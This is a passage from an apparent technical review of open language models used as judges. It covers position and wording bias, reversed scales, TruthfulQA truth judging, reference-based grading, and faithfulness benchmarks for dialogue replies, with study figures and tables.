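A judge can have a high flip rate without favoring either position overall. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs judged in both orders, it picks whichever answer is shown first on 20 pairs and whichever is shown second on another 20. Its flip rate is 40%, but it chooses each position equally often. The flip rate also includes ordinary inconsistency, so the tester should compare it with how often verdicts change when the order stays the same.

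Flip rates for open judges vary widely. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 8B was inconsistent on 76% of 1,120 pairs and Qwen3 4B on 44%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so position must have decided many of the Llama model's verdicts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports flip rates of 24% for gpt-oss 120B and 53% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 when the judges had to name a winner.

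Part of this variation comes from the test items. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that position bias occurs mostly when two texts are close in quality. On one set of texts, Gemma 3 12B kept its verdict after the order was swapped on 96% of the pairs furthest apart in quality, but on only 57% of the closest pairs. When its verdict changed, it had nearly always chosen whichever text came first.

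Other judges favour the second position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the closed Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries and chose whichever summary came second in 87% of the cases where order affected its verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more mixed, choosing whichever came second in 48% of such cases and whichever came first in 27%. A tester therefore cannot correct for position bias by assuming that every judge favours the first answer.

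The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, treating the rest as ties, as in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026). This doubles the number of judgments. Counting flips as ties is usually reasonable, since they tend to occur on pairs that are close. Randomising the order and asking once requires half as many judgments and stops either chatbot from gaining an overall advantage from position, but individual verdicts may still depend on it. If the judge can declare a tie, the tester should count complete reversals separately from cases in which the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other.

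The order in which a rubric lists its scores can affect pointwise judging too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this in six open judges by rearranging the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

### How much the wording matters

Bellibatlu and colleagues built JudgeSense to measure what happens when a prompt changes its wording but not its question. It contains 880 items:

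- 250 statements to judge true or false, from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions
- 250 summaries to rate for coherence from 1 to 5
- 250 pairs of passages, from which the judge picks the one more relevant to a search about COVID-19
- 130 pairs of chatbot answers, from which the judge picks the one that people preferred

The researchers wrote five prompts for each task and used two of them on each item. One factuality prompt begins, "Is this statement factually correct?" and another begins, "Is the following statement accurate?" Both require a yes or no answer. Each of the 25 judges evaluated every item four times, twice with each of its two prompts, and nearly all ran at temperature 0.

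Disagreement between two wordings does not by itself show that wording matters, since a judge may also disagree with itself on an identical prompt. The study therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement with the same wording.

On coherence, for example, rewording the prompt affected Llama 3.1 8B more than Qwen3 8B, even though Llama's verdicts were more consistent across wordings. Llama's self-agreement fell 33 points, from 100% of items with the same wording to 67% across wordings, while Qwen's fell 17 points, from 73% to 56%.

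The subtraction understates the effect of wording when a judge is noisy. Suppose that, for one item, one wording gives a 60% chance of "true" and another gives 40%. The more likely verdict has reversed, but two verdicts match 52% of the time with the same wording and 48% across wordings, a loss of 4 points. If the judge always gave its more likely verdict, the loss on that item would be 100 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore did not interpret results for judges that repeated their own verdicts on fewer than 90% of a task's items. The table shows the remaining losses for several open judges, in percentage points. Dashes mark the results that were too noisy.

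| Judge | Coherence | Factuality | Preference | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2 | 11.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | – | 6.0 | – | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | – | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.2 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20.8 | – | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Average of all readable judges | 18.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

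Any effect of wording on a judge's probabilities will produce an average loss above zero, so Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether the losses exceeded 2 points, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. They also grouped the judges by developer, because models from one company share training data and methods. Seven of the 25 judges came from Alibaba, and counting them as independent results would overstate the evidence. After this grouping, the losses on coherence and factuality were still clearly above 2 points. The loss on preference narrowly missed the standard, and that on relevance missed it by more.

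Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which gives the judge more scores to switch between. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changes on the original scale were also small. Gemma 4 31B gave the same score across wordings on 85% of summaries, but its weighted kappa, which penalizes small differences less than large ones, was 0.94. On two-label tasks, verdicts may look more stable than they are, because a judge can become much less sure that a statement is true without changing its answer.

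For a truth judge, an average loss of 5.7 points means that rewording alone changes about one verdict in 18. That is enough to make a comparison between two chatbots unreliable if they were judged with different prompts. The result depends on the prompts in each pair having the same meaning, which nobody checked independently. Some judges may treat "accurate" as a slightly different standard from "factually correct".

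The software around a judge can matter more than the prompt's wording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time, its self-consistency on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The result comes from a single closed model, but it is a good reason to test an open judge in the software that will later run it.

### Reversed scales and changed layouts

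If a rubric changes from "5 = excellent" to "1 = excellent", a judge that follows the descriptions should give the same verdicts with the numbers reversed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this on seven judges, four of them open, with five sets of items. They converted the reversed scores back (6 minus the score on a five-point scale) and compared them with the originals. Like Bellibatlu and colleagues, they repeated the original prompt to measure how much of the disagreement was noise.

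Reversing the scale reduced agreement by more than 2 percentage points beyond that noise in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and test set. Among the open judges, Gemma 4 31B had the largest losses. When it graded summaries, 98% of its scores stayed the same on a repeat run with the same scale, but only 81% matched after the reversal. When it graded chatbot answers on a ten-point scale, agreement fell by 33 percentage points. Qwen3.5 27B lost only 3 percentage points on the summaries.

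That comparison may be unfair to Gemma. Qwen3.5 27B repeated only 81% of its scores on the summaries even when nothing changed, so its agreement had less room to fall. Qwen and gpt-oss 120B both fell below 90% self-consistency on all five test sets, which Bellibatlu and colleagues would have considered too noisy to interpret. Gemma is clearly sensitive to the direction of the scale, but it is unclear whether the other two models are as robust as they appear.

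Reversal usually had less effect when judges checked a summary's claims against its source than when they rated its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that having an outside text to check against makes a judge more consistent, though they did not test that explanation directly. If they are right, reversal should affect a faithfulness judge less than one that rates general quality.

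Kim and colleagues also found that averaging the scores from both directions improved the open judges' accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 points over a single pass on two sets of answer pairs. But any second pass might help, since averaging reduces noise and breaks ties. In 20 comparisons, the mixed average never clearly beat both of the averages made from two passes in the same direction. A team that can run two passes therefore has little reason to reverse one of them.

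The text being judged can also change in ways that should not affect its grade. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software library from the RAND Corporation that produces such variants. The library adds blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrases the text, makes it longer or shorter, and submits identical copies. It can also rewrite an answer so that the correct verdict reverses, to check that the judge is not ignoring the text. A person can accept, edit or reject each variant.

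They tried it on four judges, of which only Llama 4 Maverick was open. That model uses 17 billion parameters at a time but has far more in total. It had the highest average score on two tests of harmful content and came a close second on a test that grades student essays from 1 to 6. Changes to layout hurt the judges' performance more than paraphrasing did on the essays and one of the harmful-content tests, while paraphrasing generally hurt it more on the other.

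These results are only suggestive. Each of the three tests used ten original items, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 points. The scores also measure whether the verdict matched the expected label, so they don't separate sensitivity from ordinary mistakes. On the essays, the judges matched the expected grade for only 37.5% of identical copies, compared with 35% to 52.5% after layout changes, so the layout may not have caused the low scores. The library is more useful for testing a team's own judge on a larger sample.

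### Stable verdicts can still be wrong

A team can repeat a prompt, reword it and reverse its scale without gold labels, so it can reject an unstable judge before paying annotators. Passing these checks does not show that a judge is accurate, since one that calls every statement true is perfectly stable. Norman and colleagues found a less extreme case in Qwen 3 8B, which almost always repeated its verdicts but strongly favoured one position.

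*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared judges' self-consistency with their agreement with human ratings. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two open judges scored each answer three times using the same rubric. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human rating. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same score all three times on 92.3%, and its correlation with the human average was slightly higher, at 0.340. The paper does not report the judges' temperature, and such high self-consistency would be unremarkable at a temperature of 0.

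The correlations may be low partly because the answers were similar in quality. All the answers came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, a very weak model by current standards, so they probably covered a narrow range of quality. A narrower range lowers the correlation even if the judge's errors stay the same size. For example, a judge whose correlation with people is 0.80 on answers of widely varying quality would have a correlation of about 0.41 if quality varied only a third as much.

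The narrow range is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It should also have weakened agreement among the annotators, yet pairs of them had an average correlation of 0.97. Nor would it explain why Llama 3 8B's scores were on average 23 points higher than people's, and Qwen2.5 7B's about 10 points higher.

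## Judging whether a statement is true

A model judging whether a statement is true may have a reference answer to check it against, or it may have to rely on what it learned in training. A judge's accuracy in one of these settings is weak evidence of its accuracy in the other. TruthfulQA, the best-known test in this area, mixes the two settings, because its first judge saw no correct answers when grading but had trained on them.

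### TruthfulQA and its first judge

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) created *TruthfulQA* to measure how often language models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One is about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a common false answer is that you may get arthritis. They tested their early questions on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model.

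Each question in TruthfulQA has several true answers, several false ones and a source, often a Wikipedia page. The standard is literal truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" therefore counts as truthful, so the researchers graded informativeness separately. An outside researcher who checked 100 questions disagreed with the labels on 7%, though some of these may have been the checker's own mistakes.

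Models answer these questions in their own words, so somebody has to grade every answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans did this by hand and then trained a cheaper substitute, GPT-judge. They fine-tuned (further trained) a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters on about 22,400 answers labelled true or false. About 6,900 of these were the test's reference answers, and models wrote the rest. To measure GPT-judge's accuracy, they trained versions without the answers from one family of models, then compared those versions' verdicts on that family's answers with human labels.

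| Answers being graded | Accuracy of GPT-judge | Accuracy of always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, usual prompt | 96.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-3 175B, prompted for long answers | 79.8% | 64.3% |
| GPT-Neo/J 6B | 93.5% | 73.3% |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 91.1% | 53.9% |
| A human participant | 89.5% | 94% |

GPT-judge is usually described as 90–96% accurate, but it did much worse on long answers. It tended to reject qualified or indirect ones, such as the reply that the ugly duckling becomes a swan in Hans Christian Andersen's story. Chatbots now write that way by default. On the human participant's answers, 94% of which were true, labeling every answer true would have been more accurate than using GPT-judge.

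The test also held out only answers, because every version of GPT-judge had been trained on all 817 questions. This was deliberate, since GPT-judge was meant only to grade answers to those questions. Its accuracy therefore does not show how well it would judge statements on other subjects.

### Open replacements

By February 2024 OpenAI had withdrawn Curie, the GPT-3 engine behind GPT-judge, so nobody could run the original judge. The model card *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B* presents an open replacement based on Meta's Llama 2 7B, along with a second model that judges informativeness. Both are intended only for TruthfulQA. For a similar reason, Kamalloo (2024) built question-answering graders from open models of 750 million and 7 billion parameters. These graders reason through each answer several times and take the most common verdict. Their agreement with people was reportedly competitive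 with that of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, tested open truth judges in more detail. They had TruthfulQA professionally translated into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, then fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on GPT-judge's training data, either in English alone or with machine translations added. In each language, annotators labelled 400 answers that four models had given to the same 100 questions. They also had to check any claims that went beyond the reference answers. The table shows Cohen's kappa between several judges and the human labels.

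| Judge | Training data | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | English | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | English | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | All five languages | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | All five languages | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Translated training data clearly helped Gemma, most of all in Catalan and Basque. Its lead over Llama 3.1 8B is less certain. With 400 answers, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.07, and probably more because the answers come from only 100 questions. Calvo Figueras and colleagues also used the same labels to pick Gemma as the best judge, which slightly inflates its score. The judge agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, but that comparison uses only 50 answers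 per language.

The Gemma judge may be lenient. It accepted 84% of Gemma 2 27B's English answers to the full set of questions, while people accepted 73% of the answers they read. In the other four languages, the judge's figure was 6 to 11 points higher than people's. But people graded answers to only 100 questions, which may have been harder than average. Bias towards another Gemma model is a less likely explanation, because a judge based on Llama gave almost the same scores.

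Many leaderboards avoid grading free text by using a multiple-choice score called MC2, which compares the probability a model assigns to the true reference answers with the probability it assigns to the false ones. MC2 agreed with the human labels much less well than the judge did, presumably because a model can assign high probability to a true answer and still write a false one. MC2 also failed to show differences between languages. Across six instruction-tuned models, the average MC2 score was 57.7 in English and 58.2 in Galician, while the judge's average fell from 76.5 to 67.1. The share of Llama 3 8B's answers that humans labelled truthful also fell, from 67% to 51%.

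Agreement between the informativeness judges and people was very low on answers from instruction-tuned models, and many of the judges labeled no answers as uninformative. People had marked between 2% and 17% of these models' answers as uninformative, depending on the model and language, so there were few such answers to detect. On a base version of Llama 3 70B, which had no instruction tuning and often declined to answer, an informativeness judge reached a kappa of 0.78.

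That failure matters because refusals count as truthful. People labelled 58% of the base model's Spanish answers truthful, compared with 36% of its English ones. But only 67% of the Spanish answers were informative, compared with 98% of the English ones. Judged on truthfulness alone, the model would have seemed to know more in Spanish.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

A judge that is given the correct answer only has to decide whether another answer means the same thing. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested judges on this task with material chosen to be easy. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with short answers, and eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules judged the results. One of the rules, "contains", accepts any answer that includes a reference answer word for word. Individual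 human graders agreed with the human majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so few of the judges' errors can be due to ambiguous questions.

Thakur and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π, which resembles kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two raters' combined labels. People scored 0.96 against their majority verdict. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88, slightly higher than the closed GPT-4 Turbo at 0.87. Llama 3 8B scored 0.59, lower than "contains" at 0.64, even though its raw agreement was above 80%.

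Most of the judges erred by accepting wrong answers. To describe this leniency, the researchers assumed that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊, whatever the answer. It follows that

share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − P_c) × P₊

share of right answers rejected = (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊).

The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to the published estimates.

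| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging, was the exception and rejected many right answers. Under these assumptions P_c equals Youden's J, so a 10-point gap in accuracy between two chatbots would measure 8.7 points with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 6.8 with JudgeLM.

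Judges had the most trouble recognizing incomplete answers as wrong. Thakur and colleagues sorted the mistakes in 900 answers from a small Llama model by type and checked which ones the best judges had caught. Llama 3 70B rejected 97% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 23% of those that gave only part of the required detail. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 34% of these incomplete answers. For example, one question asked for five Tudor monarchs, and an answer that listed "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers should have been marked wrong. A judging prompt should therefore specify how complete an answer has to be.

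Some judges also failed much simpler checks. Llama 2 70B accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure", and several judges sometimes rejected an exact copy of a reference answer. A team can run both checks on its own judge with very little effort.

A poor judge of individual answers can still rank models well. Thakur and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of the nine models with the human ranking. Spearman's correlation was 0.99 for "contains" and 0.98 for Mistral 7B, the value produced by swapping two adjacent models. Both ranked the models better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama judges did, because "contains" and Mistral 7B made more consistent errors from one model to the next. The nine models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so ranking them was easier than comparing two versions of the same chatbot would be.

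Newer models are very good at comparing answers, as the 96.5% average accuracy in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's 2026 study suggests.

### Judging without a reference

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a judge performs without a reference answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for these, and the researchers rewrote the 15 that were wrong or badly reasoned.

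Six models answered the questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 answers as correct or not. After dropping the 14% of answers without a clear consensus, the researchers had five of the models judge the rest under three conditions: with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference. The results can be split by whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly. The table gives kappas for grading one answer at a time.

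| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Could not answer: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

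Without a reference, the judges were little better than chance on questions they could not answer. Giving them a human-written answer raised kappa sharply on the same questions, so the mix of labels cannot be the main cause of the drop in kappa. It may be part of the cause, since other models probably failed those questions too, leaving few correct answers to judge, and kappa tends to fall when one label is rare. Qwen 2.5 7B with a human-written answer agreed with people better than GPT-4o did without one.

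Llama 3.3 70B answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, so without a reference its verdicts on most of them were nearly useless. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones will answer more of the questions. A team can estimate how serious the problem is in its own field by having the judge answer a sample of questions and checking its answers.

A reference answer has to be correct to be useful, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had confirmed them, and 0.46 with no reference. When Krumdick and colleagues supplied references that people had edited to be wrong, kappa fell to 0.21 because the judges rejected many correct answers, although they occasionally detected the error and overruled the reference. Having experts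 check a model's draft answers instead of writing their own is therefore a reasonable way to save their time, but using unchecked drafts can be worse than giving the judges no reference.

### Does answering well mean judging well?

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that the abilities to answer and to judge are only weakly related. Eleven models judged answers from three weaker models, without reference answers, on 21 tasks of 100 questions each. Fourteen of the tasks came from MMLU Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The others included school mathematics problems, as well as writing and conversation, where "correct" is less clearly defined.

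On MMLU Pro, Gemma 3 27B's F1 score as a judge was 89 on questions it had answered correctly and 44 on the others. This gap doesn't by itself show a strong link between answering a question correctly and judging answers to it well. The answers being judged were also more often right on the questions that the judge could answer, and all eleven judges tended to label answers correct too often, by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU Pro. A judge with this bias scores well wherever right answers are common, whether or not it can answer the questions itself.

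The researchers calculated the partial correlation between a model answering a question correctly and correctly judging an answer to it, controlling for whether that answer was right. The correlation was 0.24 for Gemma 3 27B on MMLU Pro. Across three representative datasets, 25 of 33 correlations were below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5.

Calling the correlation "weak" is misleading, because correlations between two yes-or-no outcomes are often small even when the effect is large. Suppose a judge can answer 60% of the questions. If its verdicts are right 85% of the time on those and 65% of the time on the others, the correlation is only 0.23, yet the 20-point difference in accuracy would matter to anyone using the judge. The two studies are compatible on this point.

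*Do Before You Judge* adds evidence that a model that can apparently work out the right answer does not always use it to reject a wrong one. On MMLU Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60 out of 100 when the answer they were judging was wrong.

The proposed remedy is to have the judge answer the question first, then use its own answer as the reference. This raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU Pro, it also improved the verdicts of judges that could answer more than half of the questions, but weaker judges were misled by their own wrong answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge's own answers did not help consistently, and helped far less than human-written ones. A team without references could try the method on a small labelled sample, but only with a judge that usually answers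 the questions correctly.

### When the judge shares the misconception

One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you cut an earthworm in half. The tail end dies, though the head end may survive. When Calvo Figueras and colleagues asked the question in Basque, the base models all replied that two new earthworms form. Suppose a model with the same false belief has to judge two answers.

| Answer | Gold label | Verdict without a reference | Verdict with a reference |
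|---|---|---|---|
| "Each half grows into a new earthworm." | False | True | False |
| "You don't get two worms. At best, the head end survives." | True | False | True |

Without a reference, the judge might generate the explanation that earthworms can regenerate, so each half becomes a complete animal. This sounds informed and is partly right, since some earthworms can regrow a lost tail. Repeating or rewording the prompt would probably produce the same verdict. If the prompt includes the reference "One half may survive, but you will not get two worms", the judge only has to detect that the first answer contradicts it.

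Shared misconceptions can also distort comparisons between chatbots. Suppose a judge has the wrong answer to 20 of 100 questions and judges the rest perfectly. Chatbot A gives the same 20 wrong answers and answers everything else correctly. Chatbot B answers those 20 questions correctly but gets 20 others wrong. Both are right 80% of the time, but the judge scores A at 100% and B at 60%.

Real judges show a milder version of this. Krumdick and colleagues found that models were more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves. The difference was particularly large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one. Human-written references reduced it. Choosing a judge from a different model family than the chatbots may help, but models from different companies can learn the same common errors from the web.

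### Public answer keys

Lin, Hilton and Evans put TruthfulQA's questions and answers online in 2021, so the training data of any later model may include them. A judge that has memorised the answers can score well on the test without being able to judge a new statement. Outsiders can rarely check for this, because most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data.

Even a model that was not trained on the test has an advantage. The source for the question about knuckles is Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, and many websites correct the same errors. A judge may have learned those corrections without learning anything about less famous falsehoods, such as a wrong claim about a company's product.

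Bellibatlu and colleagues took their truth items from TruthfulQA, so newer judges such as Gemma 4 31B may have memorised some of the answers. Their accuracy on these items may therefore overstate how well they would do on unfamiliar statements. Memorisation could also make their verdicts look less sensitive to rewording than they would be on such statements.

Some of the published answers may also go out of date. According to an earlier analysis that Calvo Figueras and colleagues used, 529 of the 817 questions depend on a place or time. One asks what it is illegal to do to a flag in the United States, and a new law or court ruling could change the answer. A judge that had memorised the old answer would then get credit for a false verdict.

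To check whether odd phrasing was causing models' mistakes, Lin, Hilton and Evans changed one to three words in a question so that it no longer involved a misconception. Testers could alter the statements they give a judge in the same way to look for memorisation. For example, "If you cut an earthworm in half, you get two worms" is false, but it becomes true if "an earthworm" is replaced with "a planarian", a flatworm that can regrow from either half. A judge that does much worse on altered statements than on the originals has probably memorised some of the originals, although the altered facts may also be more obscure. A team that wants an estimate that applies to its own work needs statements from its own field that have never been published with their labels.

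## Judging whether a dialogue reply is faithful to its source

A faithfulness judge has the source in its prompt, usually a passage or a few facts that the chatbot had to rely on. The task resembles grading an answer against a reference, but dialogue replies are harder to check because they mix facts with greetings and opinions, use pronouns that are clear only from earlier turns, and repeat details that came from the user.

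### Checking a reply claim by claim

Suppose a customer writes to a travel company's chatbot, "My sister and I have ten days in August. Is that enough for Kilimanjaro?" The chatbot has a brochure that reads, "Kilimanjaro is 5,895 metres high, and most climbers allow a week." It replies, "Great choice! Most climbers allow a week, so your ten days should be plenty. It's 5,895 metres high and it's in Tanzania, and the sunrise from the top is unforgettable."

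The judge first splits the reply into claims that can each be true or false on their own. It replaces pronouns, so "it's in Tanzania" becomes "Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania". Then it looks for support for each claim in the brochure and the earlier turns.

| Part of the reply | Support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Great choice!" | Makes no claim | Skip |
| Most climbers allow a week | Brochure | Supported |
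| The customer has ten days | Customer's message | Supported |
| Ten days should be enough | Follows from the two claims above | Supported |
| Kilimanjaro is 5,895 metres high | Brochure | Supported |
| Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania | None | Unsupported |
| The sunrise is unforgettable | Opinion | Depends on the rule |

One unsupported claim is normally enough to make the whole reply unfaithful. Some companies would accept a true addition like the one about Tanzania. They need the judge to separate claims that the source contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention, and then to check by other means whether the unmentioned ones are true.

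Opinions and pleasantries also need a rule. The instructions for one dialogue test, HalluDial, count a reply as unfaithful if any of its information contradicts the source or if neither the source nor the conversation can verify it. Read literally, that rule would reject the remark about the sunrise. BEGIN, an older test, has a separate "generic" label for replies too vague to check. A judging prompt can settle most of these cases in advance:

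```
Decide whether the source and the earlier conversation support
every factual claim in the reply.
Do not use your own knowledge. A true claim still fails if
neither text supports it.
Ignore greetings and opinions, but check any fact they contain.
```

Source: {source}
Earlier conversation: {earlier turns}
Reply: {reply}

List each factual claim with the words that support it.
Then write FAITHFUL or UNFAITHFUL alone on the last line.
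```

If the judge reports the share of claims that are supported, the result depends on how finely it splits the reply. In the table above, four of the five factual claims are supported, or 80%. A judge that treated "It's 5,895 metres high and it's in Tanzania" as one claim, and the sentence about the ten days as another, would report one out of two, or 50%. In *Mycelium*, a review of tests for unfaithful and untrue text, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that scores based on different ways of splitting are not interchangeable. A single verdict on the whole reply does not depend on how finely the reply is split, provided that the splitting leaves out no claim.

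Checking claims separately also multiplies false alarms. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject 14% of faithful replies that contain three claims and 40% of those that contain ten.

### Where the test replies come from

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built the dialogue test in *HaluEval* from 10,000 human-written conversations, each with a few related facts. They told ChatGPT to write a false version of a reply by swapping a name, and in 8,330 cases they told it to use a very similar name. In their example, Steven Spielberg replaces Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight*. ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each reply and then picked the more plausible one. The judge sees either the original or the false version at random, so about half the replies are unfaithful.

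HaluEval's dialogue part is a poor test of faithfulness for two reasons. First, its standard prompt gives the judge the conversation and the reply but leaves out the facts, so it tests whether the judge can assess truthfulness without a reference, for example when a reply names a film's director. Second, other papers, such as *HuDEx* (2025), include the facts in the prompt, so two scores on "HaluEval dialogue" may come from different tasks.

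The original replies are also not always faithful. In Li and colleagues' example, the correct reply adds that Nolan directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*, although the accompanying facts mention neither film. A judge that applied the faithfulness rule strictly would reject this reply and be marked wrong.

BEGIN and FaithDial rely on people instead. BEGIN has about 12,000 replies from four dialogue systems, according to *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (2024). Each reply is labelled as fully supported by the source, not fully supported, or generic. The errors arose naturally, but the systems were much weaker than current chatbots and probably made cruder mistakes. Another reason for caution is that Nahum and colleagues found that 21% of the labels in a sample were wrong. For FaithDial, annotators edited conversations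 about Wikipedia passages, rewriting unfaithful replies to make them faithful. Other researchers often build their own tests from it.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HalluDial*, built a much larger test from 4,094 FaithDial conversations. It has two parts:

- **Natural replies.** Five models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, wrote 91,785 replies from the source and the conversation. GPT-4 labelled 24% of them unfaithful.
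- **Invented replies.** GPT-4 wrote 36,714 unfaithful replies on purpose. Half contradict the source and half add something it does not mention. With 18,357 faithful replies from FaithDial, this part is 67% unfaithful.

GPT-4, rather than people, labelled the natural replies, and its labels may be unreliable. While labelling, it saw a faithful reply for comparison and three worked examples. Luo and colleagues later had the same version of GPT-4 judge the replies without this help, and its balanced accuracy against its earlier labels was only 66%.

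### How accurate open models are on dialogue

Luo and colleagues tested judges on both parts of HalluDial and on HaluEval's dialogue part. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. HalluJudge is a version of Llama 2 7B that they trained on 60% of HalluDial.

| Judge | HaluEval dialogue (50% unfaithful) | HalluDial, invented (67%) | HalluDial, natural (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 72% | 63% | 50% |
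| Vicuna 33B | 59% | 51% | 52% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53% | 54% | 57% |
| HalluJudge (7B) | 83% | 99% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 (closed) | 76% | 74% | 55% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | – | 82% | 69% |

None of the open models was much better than guessing on natural replies. Vicuna 13B's plain accuracy on them was 76%, no better than if it had called every reply faithful. Imperfect labels probably lower all the scores in the last column, so the judges may be somewhat better than they look.

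Slightly newer open models did better on HalluDial as a whole, where 40% of the replies are unfaithful. Balanced accuracy was 65% for Qwen1.5 7B, 67% for Qwen1.5 32B and 66% for Qwen1.5 72B, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Size made almost no difference within the Qwen1.5 family, but it mattered more when the judge saw a faithful reply and an invented one together and had to pick the invented one. Qwen1.5 72B was right 81% of the time and the 7B version 60%. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model labeled the second reply unfaithful almost every time.

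Li and colleagues' earlier results for open models are even lower. Five models of about 7 billion parameters scored between 18% and 46% on HaluEval's dialogue part, where guessing would give 50%. Scores that far below chance probably mean the models often failed to answer "yes" or "no". Nahum and colleagues reported accuracies averaged over BEGIN and three other datasets, so their results do not measure performance on dialogue separately.

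All these general models date from 2023 and 2024. Current open models of the same size would probably score higher, but the results don't show how much higher.

### Can a judge pass by spotting the style of invented replies?

In HaluEval's question-answering part, length alone can distinguish most invented answers from correct ones. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the invented answers average 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the invented ones. A rule that rejected every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore have a balanced accuracy of about 92%.

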